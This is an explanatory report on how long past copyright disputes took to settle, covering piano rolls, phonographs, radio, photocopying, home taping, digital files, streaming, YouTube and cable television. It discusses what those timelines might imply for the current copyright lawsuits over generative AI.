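# How long bargains over new media technologies have taken to settle, and what that implies for AI

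## What counts as a settlement, and when does the clock start and stop?

Copyright gives the makers of songs, books, films and pictures a legal say over who may copy or perform their work. Player pianos, phonographs, radio, cable television, photocopiers and streaming services each copied or carried that work in ways lawmakers had not foreseen, and each time the owners of the work and the operators of the technology had to settle who needed permission and who owed money. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or music after training on very large collections of existing work, has raised the same questions again. *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up*, a 2026 article by Rosenblatt and Singer that times six earlier disputes in music, reports that copyright owners had filed more than 90 American lawsuits over generative AI by the spring of 2026.

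The earlier disputes may hint at how long the AI ones will last, but their length depends a great deal on whose bargain we time and which event we count as its end.

### Who bargains, and over what

*The Past is Prologue* (Peters, 2025) sorts the parties to a music dispute into rights holders (mostly publishers and record labels), technology companies that develop a new format, and services such as Spotify that deliver music to listeners. A corporation can belong to more than one group. Sony, for example, owns both a record label and an electronics business. Performers also bargain, sometimes against their own labels, as do broadcasters, libraries, jukebox makers and other heavy users of creative work. Legislators can impose terms when the parties don't agree.

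Technology companies and rights holders bargain over permission, price and control, which includes how long a permission lasts and whether a competitor can get the same deal. According to Peters, general counsel of a record label, a technology company usually either buys a licence before launch or launches without one and asks forgiveness later, and rights holders sue when they think a suit will help.

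Music is more complicated because every record contains two separate pieces of property with very different legal histories. The musical work is the tune and the words, which songwriters usually assign to a publisher. The sound recording is one recorded performance of that work, which a label usually ends up owning.

A negotiated settlement is an agreement between opposing parties on permission and payment. They may reach it in a private deal, a court settlement or a law drafted from their compromise. American copyright statutes have mostly been bargains of this kind. *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (Litman, 1989) showed that Congress repeatedly asked the affected industries to negotiate the text among themselves, and that bills stalled when the talks did. The 1976 Copyright Act took 21 years to negotiate this way. Litman thought the method produced bad law because the industries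 that negotiated got narrow exemptions that fitted their needs at the time, while businesses that had not taken part ran into legal barriers later.

### The legal tools

Two kinds of payment come up often. A mechanical royalty goes to songwriters and publishers when someone reproduces their song on a record or in a file or stream. A performance right entitles its holder to payment when someone plays a work, or a recording of it, to the public, such as on the radio, at a concert or in a shop.

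A licence is a permission, which the owner can normally refuse to give. A compulsory (or statutory) licence takes that power away, so anyone who pays a set fee may use the work. This is why other singers don't need Dolly Parton's permission to record songs she wrote, an example from *Money for Something* (Scherer, 2021), a guide to music licensing for members of Congress. A collective licence covers the works of many owners, and the body that sells it shares out the money. ASCAP, which American songwriters and publishers set up in 1914, later sold such licences to radio stations. For AI, the US Copyright Office has so far preferred to let voluntary deals develop, according to AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025). Where those deals prove unworkable, the Office suggests considering extended collective licensing, under which a collective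 body may also license the works of owners who never joined it.

Sometimes a user needs no licence, because the US fair use rule allows some copying without permission. Judges apply the rule case by case, weighing four factors that include how much the user copied and how the copying affects the market for the original. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* contrasted two cases from the same appeals court. Google copied entire books but showed searchers only snippets, and the court did not hold the amount against it. Another company copied television broadcasts and let its users watch as many ten-minute clips as they liked, and the court held the amount clearly against it. Neither a technology firm nor a copyright owner can be very sure beforehand whether a new product will qualify as fair use.

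The backstop is what happens by law if talks fail. For some compulsory licences, the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three administrative law judges, sets the rate. Where no such licence exists, the backstop is usually a trial. Parties consider the backstop when they bargain, so a change in it can help or hinder a settlement.

### Possible starts and possible ends

The date of invention is the easiest starting point to look up and probably the least useful. Thomas Edison recorded sound on tin foil in 1877, but manufacturers could not produce recordings in volume for another 24 years.

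Rosenblatt and Singer start their clock when a technology had everything it needed to become a mass medium for music. For recordings they choose 1901. By then Edison had a process for moulding cylinders in quantity, and that year the new Victor company introduced its ten-inch disc. But 1893, when Edison brought out a phonograph for consumers, is also defensible. Starting eight years earlier would make little difference to a dispute that lasted 70 years, but it would double the length of one that lasted 8.

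Starting the clock at the first demand for payment or the first lawsuit gives a firm date, but owners object at very different stages. Some sue over a product that few people have bought, and others wait until an industry has grown up around it.

The end is harder to fix, because at least four events could count:

- The first licence between two companies. It proves that a deal is possible, but it may tell an outsider little about what anyone else will get.
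- Industry-wide terms, meaning terms open to most users and most owners in a field.
- The end of a lawsuit. This binds the parties, and it can come through a ruling or a dismissal as easily as through an agreement.
- Legal quiet, the point after which no court ruling or statute changes the rules for a technology in a significant way. Rosenblatt and Singer stop their clock here, and they ignore later bills that failed. Nobody can recognise legal quiet until some years after it has begun, and one side may still be thoroughly unhappy when it arrives.

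### Player pianos and phonographs

Player pianos and phonographs both raised the legal question of whether a device that plays a song copies it. American law protected sheet music but had no clear rule for a roll of punched paper or a wax cylinder.

The first known licence dates from 1882, when the Automatic Music Paper Company paid the songwriter Harry Kennedy a fee to put "Cradle's Empty, Baby's Gone" on a piano roll. No court had ordered the payment, which is recorded in court files behind Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018). Kennedy and the company then sued the inventor John McTammany over another roll of the same song. In 1888 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled against them, holding that a punched roll did not infringe the copyright in the music. In 1901 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the same result for songs on wax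 cylinders.

By then the business was growing fast. In 1902 Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 player instruments in use, and manufacturers made between 1 and 1.5 million rolls, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *White-Smith Music Pub. Co. v. Apollo Co.* (1908). That year the Aeolian Company, successor to the firm that had paid Kennedy, signed contracts with many of the leading music publishers. The publishers promised Aeolian the right to put their songs on rolls if the courts found that such a right existed, and Aeolian agreed to finance a lawsuit to establish it.

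The music publisher White-Smith sued Apollo, a seller of player pianos and rolls. *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908), an account of the outcome in the trade paper The Talking Machine World, places the case's early days about six years before, which fits the date of Aeolian's contracts. White-Smith lost in the trial court in August 1905, then on appeal, and then in the Supreme Court on 24 February 1908. The justices held that a copy of a piece of music was a written or printed record of it "in intelligible notation", and that even skilled roll-makers could not read a roll as a musician reads a score. They said that if manufacturers were using music without paying for it, that was a matter for Congress. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reluctantly agreed with the decision, but thought that anything that mechanically reproduced a tune ought to count as a copy, by a new statute if need be.

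Composers therefore lost in court but gained a royalty a little over a year later. Harry Henn, a Cornell law professor, traced how this happened in a study that appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). Bills to give composers control over mechanical reproduction had been before Congress since May 1906. At the hearings that June, a lawyer for player-piano manufacturers warned that such a right would hand the roll business to one company, meaning Aeolian. He said his clients did not mind paying composers something, as long as every manufacturer that paid could use the music. The composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained that manufacturers were paying them nothing. Congress then waited for the Supreme Court's ruling.

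Hearings resumed in March 1908, and Senator Smoot, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that the interested groups try to agree on a bill. Songwriters, piano manufacturers and phonograph companies all accepted the idea of a universal royalty. They also nearly agreed on two cents a copy, but the phonograph companies thought that was too much for cheap records. Some music publishers objected, and the session ended in June without a bill. Several more drafts followed in the next session, some with royalty stamps and others with percentage rates, and Congress passed a flat two-cent version in the session's last days. The President signed it on 4 March 1909.

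Congress's *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909) let a song's owner keep it off records. But once the owner had recorded it, or let someone else do so, "any other person" could make similar use of it by paying two cents for each roll, cylinder or disc. The rule applied only to songs published and copyrighted after the Act took effect on 1 July 1909, so manufacturers could still use older songs for free.

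Manufacturers had just won in the Supreme Court, but the win gave them little security, because by 1908 most committee members wanted to recognise composers' rights in some form. The main open question was whether to attach a compulsory licence. Without one, Aeolian stood to gain enormously, since the House committee found that it held contracts with more than 80 leading publishers, for terms of at least 35 years. White-Smith's treasurer called the danger of monopoly greatly exaggerated, and a pamphlet that Aeolian sponsored pointed out that the company's contracts excluded sound recordings and did not cover all popular music, though both had an interest in playing down the danger. Whether or not it was exaggerated, the fear of monopoly gave rival manufacturers a reason to prefer paying two cents to risking having no access at all. Composers had reason to settle too, because the court ruling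 gave them nothing if no new law passed.

The 1909 compromise covered the song but gave no copyright to the singer, the band or the company that made the record. More than a dozen later bills would have created one, and Rosenblatt and Singer describe why they failed. Opponents argued that recordings were not creative enough, that state law already protected them, or that the Constitution did not allow such a copyright. Broadcasters and jukebox makers did not want to pay another fee, and publishers and songwriters did not want to share their income. Even the musicians' union objected, partly because it feared that a fixed statutory fee would weaken its members' bargaining position with the labels. Supporters disagreed about whether the label or the performer should own the right.

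Bootleg albums, which became a serious worry for the labels in the late 1960s, broke the deadlock. The labels wanted one federal law against unauthorised copying in place of 50 state ones. Such a law did not need to include a performance right, and radio stations softened their opposition once it was left out, because they would owe nothing. The House Judiciary Committee's *Prohibiting Piracy of Sound Recordings* (1971) accordingly described a "limited copyright in sound recordings". Congress passed the Sound Recording Act that October, for recordings made from February 1972 onwards. It contained no compulsory licence, so a label could refuse anyone who wanted to copy its records. Many other countries had already accepted the principle of protecting recordings in the Rome Convention of 1961, a treaty on the rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters.

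Here is how many years the same history gives, depending on the start and the end:

| Clock starts at | First licence, for a piano roll (1882) | Supreme Court ruling (1908) | Compulsory licence for songs (1909) | Copyright in recordings (1971) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of the phonograph (1877) | 5 | 31 | 32 | 94 |
| First lawsuit, over a piano roll (1888) | already signed | 20 | 21 | 83 |
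| Mass use of recordings (1901) | already signed | 7 | 8 | 70 |

Changing the start date moves a result by at most 24 years, while choosing between the composers' bargain and the record makers' bargain moves it by 62. Individual deals can also be misleading signs of a settlement. The 1882 licence came 27 years before general terms existed, and the exclusive contracts that Aeolian signed 20 years after that licence made general terms more urgent but were not a step towards them.

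### Three clocks

Comparing one technology with another takes three clocks. Launch, in the first two, means arrival as a mass medium and not the first sale.

- Launch to industry-wide terms. It measures how long users and owners waited for terms that most of them could use. For songs on records the answer is 8 years.
- Launch to legal quiet. For sound recordings it is 70 years, and this is the clock behind Rosenblatt and Singer's published table of durations.
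- Lawsuit to settlement. It runs from the filing of a suit until the opposing sides reach terms. For White-Smith it is about 7 years, from around 1902 to the 1909 Act, because the ruling of 1908 ended the case without settling the dispute. Starting from Kennedy's failed suit would make it 21.

Of the three, legal quiet needs the most care, because rules can go almost unchanged for nearly half a century and still not be final. When Henn wrote in 1956, Congress had changed the composers' provisions since 1909 only by moving a semicolon and renumbering a section. But it replaced the whole 1909 Act in 1976, and in 2018 it rewrote the licensing of songs for streaming services.

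Some bargains have not ended. American AM and FM stations still pay labels and performers nothing for playing their records, so that dispute is a censored case, meaning it was unsettled when observed and only its minimum duration is known. Dropping such cases would make settlements look faster on average than they are, because the slowest bargains are the most likely to be unsettled. It would also bias a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Choosing those comparable cases, called the reference class, takes judgement too. Recorded music looks like a quick settlement if the class includes the composers of 1909 but leaves out the record makers of 1971.

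## How long has it taken, by the measurements published so far?

Rosenblatt and Singer measured how long the law took to settle for six music technologies after each arrived as a mass medium. For recorded music, they used 1971, when the law was settled for record makers, instead of 1909, when it was settled for composers.

| Technology | Start | Last significant legal event | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
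| Phonograph records | 1901, cylinders and discs in volume | 1971, copyright in recordings | 70 |
| Radio | 1924, national networks | 1995, royalties from digital radio | 71 |
| Home taping | 1966, music cassettes | 1984, Supreme Court ruling on Sony's video recorder | 18 |
| Digital files | 1999, Napster | 2011, ruling on online storage of users' music | 12 |
| Interactive streaming | 2001, first subscription services | 2018, Music Modernization Act | 17 |
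| User uploads | 2005, YouTube | 2013, ruling for YouTube against Viacom | 8 |

The six disputes in the table lasted a median of 17.5 years and a mean of 32.7. The mean is much higher because records and radio account for 141 of the 196 total years. The other four disputes averaged just under 14 years, and none of the six lasted close to 32.7. The median is therefore the better guide to an ordinary dispute, although two of the six lasted four times as long.

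*Copyright Law*, an article Rosenblatt wrote for the Copyright Clearance Center, repeats these durations and adds photocopying, at 36 years. The Center sells companies licences to copy journal articles and similar material. The 36 years run from the first production Xerox machine, in 1959, to 1995, when an appeals court ruled that the oil company Texaco had infringed copyright by letting its researchers copy journal articles without a licence. With photocopying included, the median of the seven durations is 18 years and the mean is 33.1 years.

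All seven cases were disputes. Rosenblatt and Singer left out the compact disc because record companies helped to design and launch it, and because it raised no important new copyright question. That is reasonable in a study of disruption, and AI is certainly in dispute. But because the averages exclude undisputed formats, they overstate how long it takes to fit an ordinary new format into copyright law.

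### Have the disputes become shorter?

Rosenblatt and Singer conclude that the time needed to settle has generally fallen, to a minimum of 8 years in the United States. In the Copyright Clearance Center article, Rosenblatt shows the same decline by era. Records and radio, which came before consumer electronics were widespread, took 70 and 71 years. Photocopiers and cassettes took 36 and 18, and the digital services took 12, 17 and 8. Rosenblatt and Singer warn against drawing conclusions from so few data points, but they call the pattern "clear, if rough".

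They offer two explanations. One is that copyright owners stop pressing for legal remedies once their revenue moves to a newer technology. Music downloads fit this explanation well. Spotify launched in the United States in 2011, the year of the last ruling on digital files, and by 2016 streaming revenue had grown more than fivefold while download revenue had fallen by almost half.

Home taping fits less well. Rosenblatt and Singer argue that the compact disc drew listeners away from cassettes, but they also report that cassettes overtook vinyl as the labels' biggest source of revenue in 1984, the year their measurement ends, and stayed there until 1990. The labels hadn't lost interest in taping either. Litman lists Senate hearings on a home audio recording bill in 1985 and 1986, and joint hearings on digital audio tape in 1987. In 1992 Congress put a levy on digital recorders and blank digital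 media. Rosenblatt and Singer leave that law out because digital tape never caught on with consumers.

Their other explanation is that a new, bigger threat takes up the owners' attention. A bill that would have required upload sites to accommodate tools that identify copyrighted works failed in 2022 and again after it was reintroduced in 2023. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and the trade groups had turned to AI.

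Neither explanation gives much reason to expect a quick end to the AI disputes. Rosenblatt and Singer point out that 16 or 17 years separated cassettes from compact discs, compact discs from Napster, and YouTube from the first consumer AI music generators. They think that if AI is as disruptive as people expect, its successor in the music business may be a long way off. Owners would then be unlikely to drop the AI dispute because something newer had replaced AI, so the dispute would have to end through lawsuits and business deals. They say they are "not in a position to offer any sort of prediction at all" about new legislation.

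### Other ways to count

Every stopping point and several of the starting points are judgement calls, so someone else could reasonably get quite different numbers from the same history.

| Technology | Published years | Other defensible counts |
|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 70 | 8, to the 1909 licence for songs; 60 in many other countries, to the Rome Convention |
| Radio | 71 | 94, to the 2018 law on digital royalties for pre-1972 recordings; at least 102, since AM and FM stations still pay nothing for recordings |
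| Photocopying | 36 | 17, to the 1976 Copyright Act |
| Home taping | 18 | 9, from Sony's 1975 video recorder to the ruling on it; 26, from cassettes to the 1992 levy |
| Digital files | 12 | at least 26, because a file-sharing case was before the Supreme Court in late 2025 |
| Interactive streaming | 17 | 11 from the iPhone; 7 from Spotify's American launch |
| User uploads | 8 | 14 or 19 in the European Union |

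Radio's 71 years are the hardest to defend. The 1995 law gave labels and performers a royalty from digital services but not from AM and FM. Rosenblatt and Singer end the count there because so much listening has since moved to services that pay. It isn't clear how much has moved. The article for the Copyright Clearance Center says that digital services account for most radio listening, while the journal article says "a good portion" and cites two surveys in which online streams made up 39% and 13% of listening to AM and FM stations. If "radio" means AM and FM, the case is censored at 102 years.

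The start date for streaming is also doubtful. Rosenblatt and Singer begin in 2001 but report that slow connections, poor playback equipment and an unfamiliar subscription model kept these services small for their first decade. By their own rule, which counts from when the pieces for a mass medium came together, the start seems to be 2007 or 2011. Counting from 2011 would make streaming the quickest dispute in the table.

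For user uploads, the American and European counts differ because the content industries' trade groups, after failing to persuade Congress, turned to the European Union and eventually won there. The EU's 2019 directive required sites such as YouTube to seek licences for copyrighted material in users' uploads, and the last member states wrote it into national law in 2024. The American count of 8 years leaves out the time the trade groups spent continuing the dispute in Europe.

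Rosenblatt and Singer ignore failed bills, so they can date the end of a bargain to a time when a campaign is still running. For example, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on royalties from AM and FM stations in December 2025, 30 years after the end point Rosenblatt and Singer give for radio.

### Equal time for each technology

Recent technologies have had less time to produce a late legal event, which alone would make their measured durations shorter, whatever the true trend. YouTube turned 21 in 2026, so its legal history could not be as long as radio's until 2076.

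Photocopying shows how a late lawsuit can change the count. In 1984 the dispute would have seemed settled after 17 years, because a court had ruled that government medical librarians could copy journal articles for researchers and Congress had dealt with the subject in the 1976 Act. According to *Generative AI*, a lecture by a Berkeley copyright scholar (Samuelson, 2025), that Act exempted library copying for research but left most other research and educational copying to the courts. Publishers sued Texaco in 1985, and the 1995 ruling more than doubled the figure.

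One check is to give every technology the same 21 years that YouTube has had, and to measure the time to the last significant event in that period. For records, that event is the 1909 licence for songs, after 8 years. For radio, it is probably a 1940 appeals court ruling, after 16 years, that stations could buy records and play them on air without permission. For photocopying, it comes after 17 years. The other four keep their published figures because their last events fall within the 21 years. In order of launch, the durations become 8, 16, 17, 18, 12, 17 and 8 years, which no longer show a downward trend.

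This shows that the trend depends entirely on what happened to the three oldest technologies after their twenty-first year. Nobody knows yet whether streaming and upload sites will go through similar events. The result doesn't prove that disputes are as slow as ever, because a 21-year limit also hides any real difference between long disputes and very long ones.

### Law and agreement

Legal quiet can come without an agreement, though some of Rosenblatt and Singer's end points were bargains. The 1971 law on recordings rested on a compromise with broadcasters, and trade associations for music publishers and streaming services negotiated the 2018 law. But the disputes over home taping, digital files, user uploads and photocopying all ended with court rulings. Copyright owners won only the photocopying case outright. In the others, judges largely decided that existing law already allowed what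 the technology companies were doing, so it is a stretch to say that the law "caught up".

Deals often came much sooner than legal quiet:

- In 2001, the year the streaming clock starts, record labels and music publishers agreed on a way to license songs for the new services.
- Warner Music signed with YouTube in September 2006, sixteen months after the site opened to the public.
- Apple had licences from the major labels for its download store by 2003, four years after Napster appeared.

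An early deal may not last, though. The 2001 arrangement caused little complaint while streaming was small, but the services often couldn't tell which songwriters they owed, and by the mid-2010s publishers were suing over unpaid royalties. Rosenblatt and Singer also note that a settled lawsuit sets a business precedent but not a legal one. AI companies and copyright owners could therefore have many working contracts years before their legal disputes die down, and the published durations would be of little use in predicting when those contracts will be signed.

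Of the seven disputes, the three that Congress ended lasted 70, 71 and 17 years, and the four that courts ended lasted 36, 18, 12 and 8. Congress ended the oldest disputes, and with so few cases it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from who ended them or from when they took place. It is plausible that courts are quicker, since a judge can rule without the consent of every industry involved.

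### Who is doing the measuring

The Copyright Clearance Center gains if companies believe that waiting for the law takes years and that buying a licence is safer. In the Texaco case, the court counted the availability of the Center's licence against the company's claim of fair use, and many more companies signed up afterwards. Rosenblatt is a consultant whose clients include content and technology companies. He also advises a collective licensing society and sits on the peer review board of the journal that published his study with Singer.

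These connections don't cast much doubt on the dates, which anyone can check, but they matter more for the choice of end points. For example, the period measured for photocopying ends with the ruling that made the Center's licence important.

### What earlier scholars add

The other scholars who have compared these episodes mostly explain why copyright disputes last so long, without timing a series of them. Litman is most useful on disputes that end in Congress, because she shows how much depends on which industries are invited to negotiate.

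For the talks that led to the 1909 Act, the Librarian of Congress invited authors, publishers, libraries, printers' unions and others that the existing law already served, but not the makers of piano rolls, phonographs or films. The piano-roll and phonograph companies joined the later negotiations, but the film industry took little interest in copyright law, and the compromise left it exposed. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that showing a film of *Ben Hur* infringed the copyright in the novel, and the film's producer paid $25,000 to settle.

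Litman gives other examples of Congress waiting for industry. In the 1920s and 1930s, attempts to change American law so that the country could join the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, failed when industry talks collapsed. The United States didn't join until the late 1980s. In the spring of 1988, a House subcommittee repeatedly scheduled work on a satellite television bill and cancelled each session because the networks and satellite companies had not agreed. They reached a deal in July, and the bill became law that autumn. Litman found one notable exception, a 1980 amendment on computer software whose text came from an expert commission.

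Depoorter argues in *Technology and Uncertainty* (2009) that delay tends to cause more delay. While the law is unclear, people get used to copying for free and feel a loss when someone tries to stop them. Copyright owners invest in technical locks, and users in breaking them. Courts hesitate and leave the question to Congress, where interest groups have more influence and a compromise may be hard to reach.

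Depoorter expects rapid technological change to make the delay worse, whereas Rosenblatt and Singer found shorter disputes in the period when technology was changing fastest. Both could be right, because rapid change can happen faster than lawmakers can respond and can also replace a technology before its owners and users have finished arguing about it. A short dispute may then only mean that people stopped caring.

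Samuelson's comparison of photocopying, home taping, the internet and book scanning supports Depoorter's point about habits. Her talk appears in *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), a conference transcript from Silicon Flatirons, the University of Colorado's technology law centre. She recalls that 5 million American households owned video recorders by the time the Supreme Court heard the Sony case. Sony's lawyer opened by telling the justices that the film studios wanted to take those machines away. By the time courts ruled on Google's book scanning in the 2010s, she says, everyone was using its book search.

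She also sees a difference in the politics, because earlier fights usually set one or two industries against a particular machine, while AI has upset every creative industry at least somewhat. At the same conference Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, said that these industries want different things from AI and that old alliances have broken down. News organisations, for instance, used to support fair use and are now suing AI companies. Samuelson thinks the politics have so far been less intense than in some earlier fights, so the wider opposition need not mean a longer dispute in the courts. But if Litman is right that Congress waits for the affected industries to agree, a general AI copyright law would need the consent of more parties than the laws on recordings, digital radio or streaming did.

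## How long did radio, cable and satellite television take?

Rosenblatt and Singer count 71 years for radio, ending with a law on payment for recordings. They study music, so they leave out television. Radio stations had reached terms with songwriters half a century before that law, about 21 years after the first commercial broadcast. A boycott and an antitrust case settled that dispute. Cable operators took 28 years to reach terms with the owners of television programmes, and satellite operators took about 9. In both cases, the industries negotiated a compromise and Congress wrote it into law.

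### Radio and the songwriters

The 1909 Copyright Act let songwriters charge for public performances of their songs for profit, but no songwriter could watch every theatre and dance hall. The songwriters' society ASCAP therefore sold businesses a blanket licence, which covered all its members' songs for one annual fee. According to Litman, an ASCAP representative first offered the owner a licence, which cost a cinema ten cents a seat each year. If the owner refused, ASCAP monitored the premises, recorded which of its songs the business used, and sued. Many owners bought a licence to end the lawsuit, and those who fought on routinely lost.

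The first commercial radio station opened in November 1920, and by 1923 the country had more than 500. Makers of radio sets ran some of the early stations to give people a reason to buy a set. Station owners seem to have given copyright little thought until ASCAP asked them for money. By July 1922 songwriters and publishers were arguing in Popular Radio (1922) that a broadcast was a public performance for profit, even though listeners paid the station nothing. ASCAP began collecting fees from stations in 1923.

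The courts mostly agreed with the songwriters. In 1923 a federal court in New Jersey held that a broadcast could be a performance for profit even if listeners heard it free. The station belonged to Bamberger's, a department store that used it for publicity. A New York court ruled in 1924 that a broadcaster had not performed the music publicly, but in 1925 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that a broadcast was a public performance even though its audience was scattered across many homes. So within five years of the first commercial broadcast, stations had largely lost the argument that they owed nothing.

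The broadcasters asked Congress to abolish ASCAP, or at least to exempt them. In 1925 the House set up talks on a general copyright bill, but the broadcasters walked out after a bitter exchange with ASCAP at an early meeting. The resulting bill did nothing for them, so they joined record companies and theatre owners in blocking it. In 1931 the House passed a version with amendments that restricted ASCAP, but it stalled behind a filibuster in the Senate. A few years later the Senate passed a bill the broadcasters could accept, and opposition from authors, composers, publishers and film companies killed it in the House.

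That left the price. In April 1932 ASCAP postponed a new set of rates until September so that committees from both sides could negotiate, according to a letter in the Broadcasters' News Bulletin (1932). The board of the National Association of Broadcasters then recommended ASCAP's formula to its members. Broadcasting (1932), a trade magazine, reported a fee of 3% on commercial programmes for the first twelve months. By 1940 the rate was 5%. (Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* gives 5% for 1932, which seems to be the later figure.)

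The 1932 formula could count as industry-wide terms, since any station could buy the licence. But ASCAP could ask for more whenever the licences ran out, and stations could not get most popular songs anywhere else. In 1939 it proposed a graduated scale that would have brought in about $9 million a year. Broadcasting (1941) put ASCAP's 1940 income under the 5% licence at roughly $5.1 million.

The broadcasters responded in 1939 by founding a competitor, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), which they wholly owned. Like ASCAP, it sold a blanket licence to its whole catalogue. Stations bought 73,692 shares during its first licence period, according to NAB Reports (1941), the association's bulletin. Broadcasting (1950) later described it as important that networks, their affiliates and independent stations had all worked together, which they had not managed before.

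ASCAP's licences ran out at the end of 1940, and on 1 January 1941 the networks and many stations stopped playing its music. They replaced songs by Irving Berlin, Cole Porter and Jerome Kern with Latin American ballads, songs that were out of copyright and the few hits that BMI had found so far. Time magazine put ASCAP's catalogue at 2 million works and BMI's at 200,000. By the spring BMI was reporting that record companies had sold more than 4 million records of its own songs, and another 6 million of songs from its affiliated publishers.

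The Justice Department was pursuing ASCAP at the same time for breaking antitrust law. Just before the boycott, ASCAP had refused to sign a consent decree, a settlement with the government that a court can enforce. It signed one early in 1941, which took effect on 1 June. ASCAP could no longer demand exclusive rights from its members, so a station could go directly to a songwriter for permission. It also had to let stations choose to pay only for programmes that used its music, instead of paying the blanket fee, and it had to treat similar customers alike. BMI accepted similar restrictions.

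Mutual was the first network to settle, in May 1941. *What ASCAP-Mutual Deal Implies* (Bodec, 1941) gave the price as 3% of the network's commercial revenue until the end of 1944 and a higher rate for the following five years. The broadcasters' association complained in NAB Reports that ASCAP had still not offered a licence that complied with the decree. NBC and CBS held out until October, when ASCAP accepted 2.75% from networks and 2.25% from local stations.

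Broadcasting estimated that these rates would bring ASCAP about $3 million a year, 40% less than it had earned in 1940 and a third of what it had asked for. The magazine wrote for broadcasters, so it may have exaggerated ASCAP's defeat, but the percentages also suggest a defeat. Some broadcasters were still unhappy. Broadcasting printed an objection from John Gillin, who managed a station in Omaha. He said that signing another blanket contract was "tantamount to sabotaging BMI", because stations that had paid for ASCAP's whole catalogue would have less reason to use BMI's.

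BMI and the antitrust case helped end the dispute in different ways. Before 1940, a station without an ASCAP licence had to do without most popular music or risk a lawsuit. After 1940, BMI gave stations an alternative, so if talks failed they could keep broadcasting while ASCAP lost its radio income. The antitrust decree changed the kind of contract ASCAP could insist on but did not set a price. Without BMI, stations would probably still have paid whatever ASCAP asked, though with a choice of contract types. BMI might not have been enough without the decree either, because it had only a tenth as many songs as ASCAP.

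In 1950, an amended decree allowed a federal court to set a reasonable fee if ASCAP and a customer could not agree. The University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes* notes that the decree still governs ASCAP and that stations and songwriters still resent each other over royalties. These royalties were for songs, and stations went on playing recordings without paying for the recordings themselves.

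### Cable television and the programme owners

Cable television began around 1948 as a way to improve reception in towns cut off from television stations by hills or distance. An operator put up a tall antenna, amplified the signals it picked up and ran wires to subscribers' homes. Operators charged subscribers but paid nothing for the programmes.

The test case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), concerned a West Virginia cable company that carried the signals of five television stations and added no programmes of its own. United Artists had licensed films to those stations, but the licences did not cover cable, and several expressly excluded it. Under the 1909 Copyright Act, the cable company owed money only if carrying the signals counted as "performing" the films, and it was unclear whether it did.

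The Copyright Office tried to answer the question in the general revision bill that eventually became the 1976 Act. According to Litman, the bill's 1965 draft exempted operators only if they charged nothing and altered nothing, which would have left almost every commercial system liable. Meanwhile, operators had begun using microwave links to bring in stations from distant cities. Cable could now offer more channels than an ordinary antenna, and broadcasters who had welcomed it for improving their reception began to see it as a competitor.

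Cable operators suffered two defeats in 1966. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, ordered them to carry every local station and sharply restricted their use of distant ones. Two months later a federal court in New York held that Fortnightly had infringed United Artists' copyrights. The cable industry then proposed a compromise under which operators could carry local signals free and distant ones for a statutory fee. The House Judiciary Committee preferred a plan from Representative Robert Kastenmeier that would have left operators fully liable for some distant signals. After an angry debate in 1967, the House cut the cable section and passed the rest of the bill. Talks resumed, then stalled again when the Supreme Court agreed to hear Fortnightly's appeal.

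On 10 June 1968 the Court held that the FCC had authority to regulate cable. A week later it reversed the ruling against Fortnightly, reasoning that a cable system did much the same job as a viewer's own antenna, and that viewers do not perform the programmes they watch. Cable operators therefore owed nothing under the 1909 Act for carrying local stations.

The FCC promptly took away much of what they had won. Its new rules barred operators from bringing distant stations into the major television markets unless those stations gave permission. City viewers mostly had decent reception already, so extra channels were the main thing cable could sell them.

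Under that pressure the cable and broadcasting trade associations reached a deal in 1969, but the broadcasters' association could not get its members to ratify it. The Senate committee still used parts of the deal to draft a compulsory licence. The FCC then proposed letting operators import some distant stations if they paid a fee to support public television. Operators would also have had to replace the advertisements in commercial stations' programmes with advertisements from local stations. Litman reports that only the public broadcasters liked the plan.

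The FCC and the Senate committee then asked for help from Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy. His first attempts at mediation failed. In 1971 he drew up a proposal and told the parties to take it or leave it. Under it, programme owners would accept a compulsory licence, and cable operators would get access to a limited number of distant stations. FCC rules would keep imported signals from duplicating programmes to which a local station had exclusive rights. The parties grudgingly accepted this "consensus agreement", and the FCC issued matching rules in 1972.

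In March 1974 the Supreme Court ruled for cable again, holding in a case between the operator Teleprompter and the CBS network that importing distant signals was not a performance either. Cable operators, who had promised to support a fee, began to disown that part of the agreement. The Senate kept the licence in its bill anyway. The cable association then made a separate deal with the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade group. The House put its terms into the bill, and Congress enacted it in October 1976.

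Under the final terms, operators paid nothing to carry local stations or distant network stations. For other distant stations they owed a royalty that rose with the number they imported. Broadcasters had not taken part in the last negotiation and did worse than in the Senate's version, which had entitled them to a share of the royalties.

### Why the owners won payment after losing in court

Programme owners lost both Supreme Court cases but still got a royalty, eight years after the first ruling. Composers had also got a royalty in 1909, only one year after losing in court.

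One reason is that both rulings interpreted the word "perform" in the 1909 Act, which Congress was already replacing. The revision bill defined the word broadly enough to include any transmission to the public, and by 1965 the other industries had more or less accepted that approach. If the bill had passed with the new definition and no cable section, operators would have been liable for every programme they carried, so getting that section mattered more to them than favourable rulings on the old Act.

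Another reason was that the FCC controlled which signals operators could carry, so they could win every copyright case and still be unable to import the stations they wanted. Whitehead's proposal linked the two issues by giving operators access to distant signals in return for agreeing to pay for them. After the Teleprompter ruling, operators tried to keep the access without paying, but they had little time before a new Act came in.

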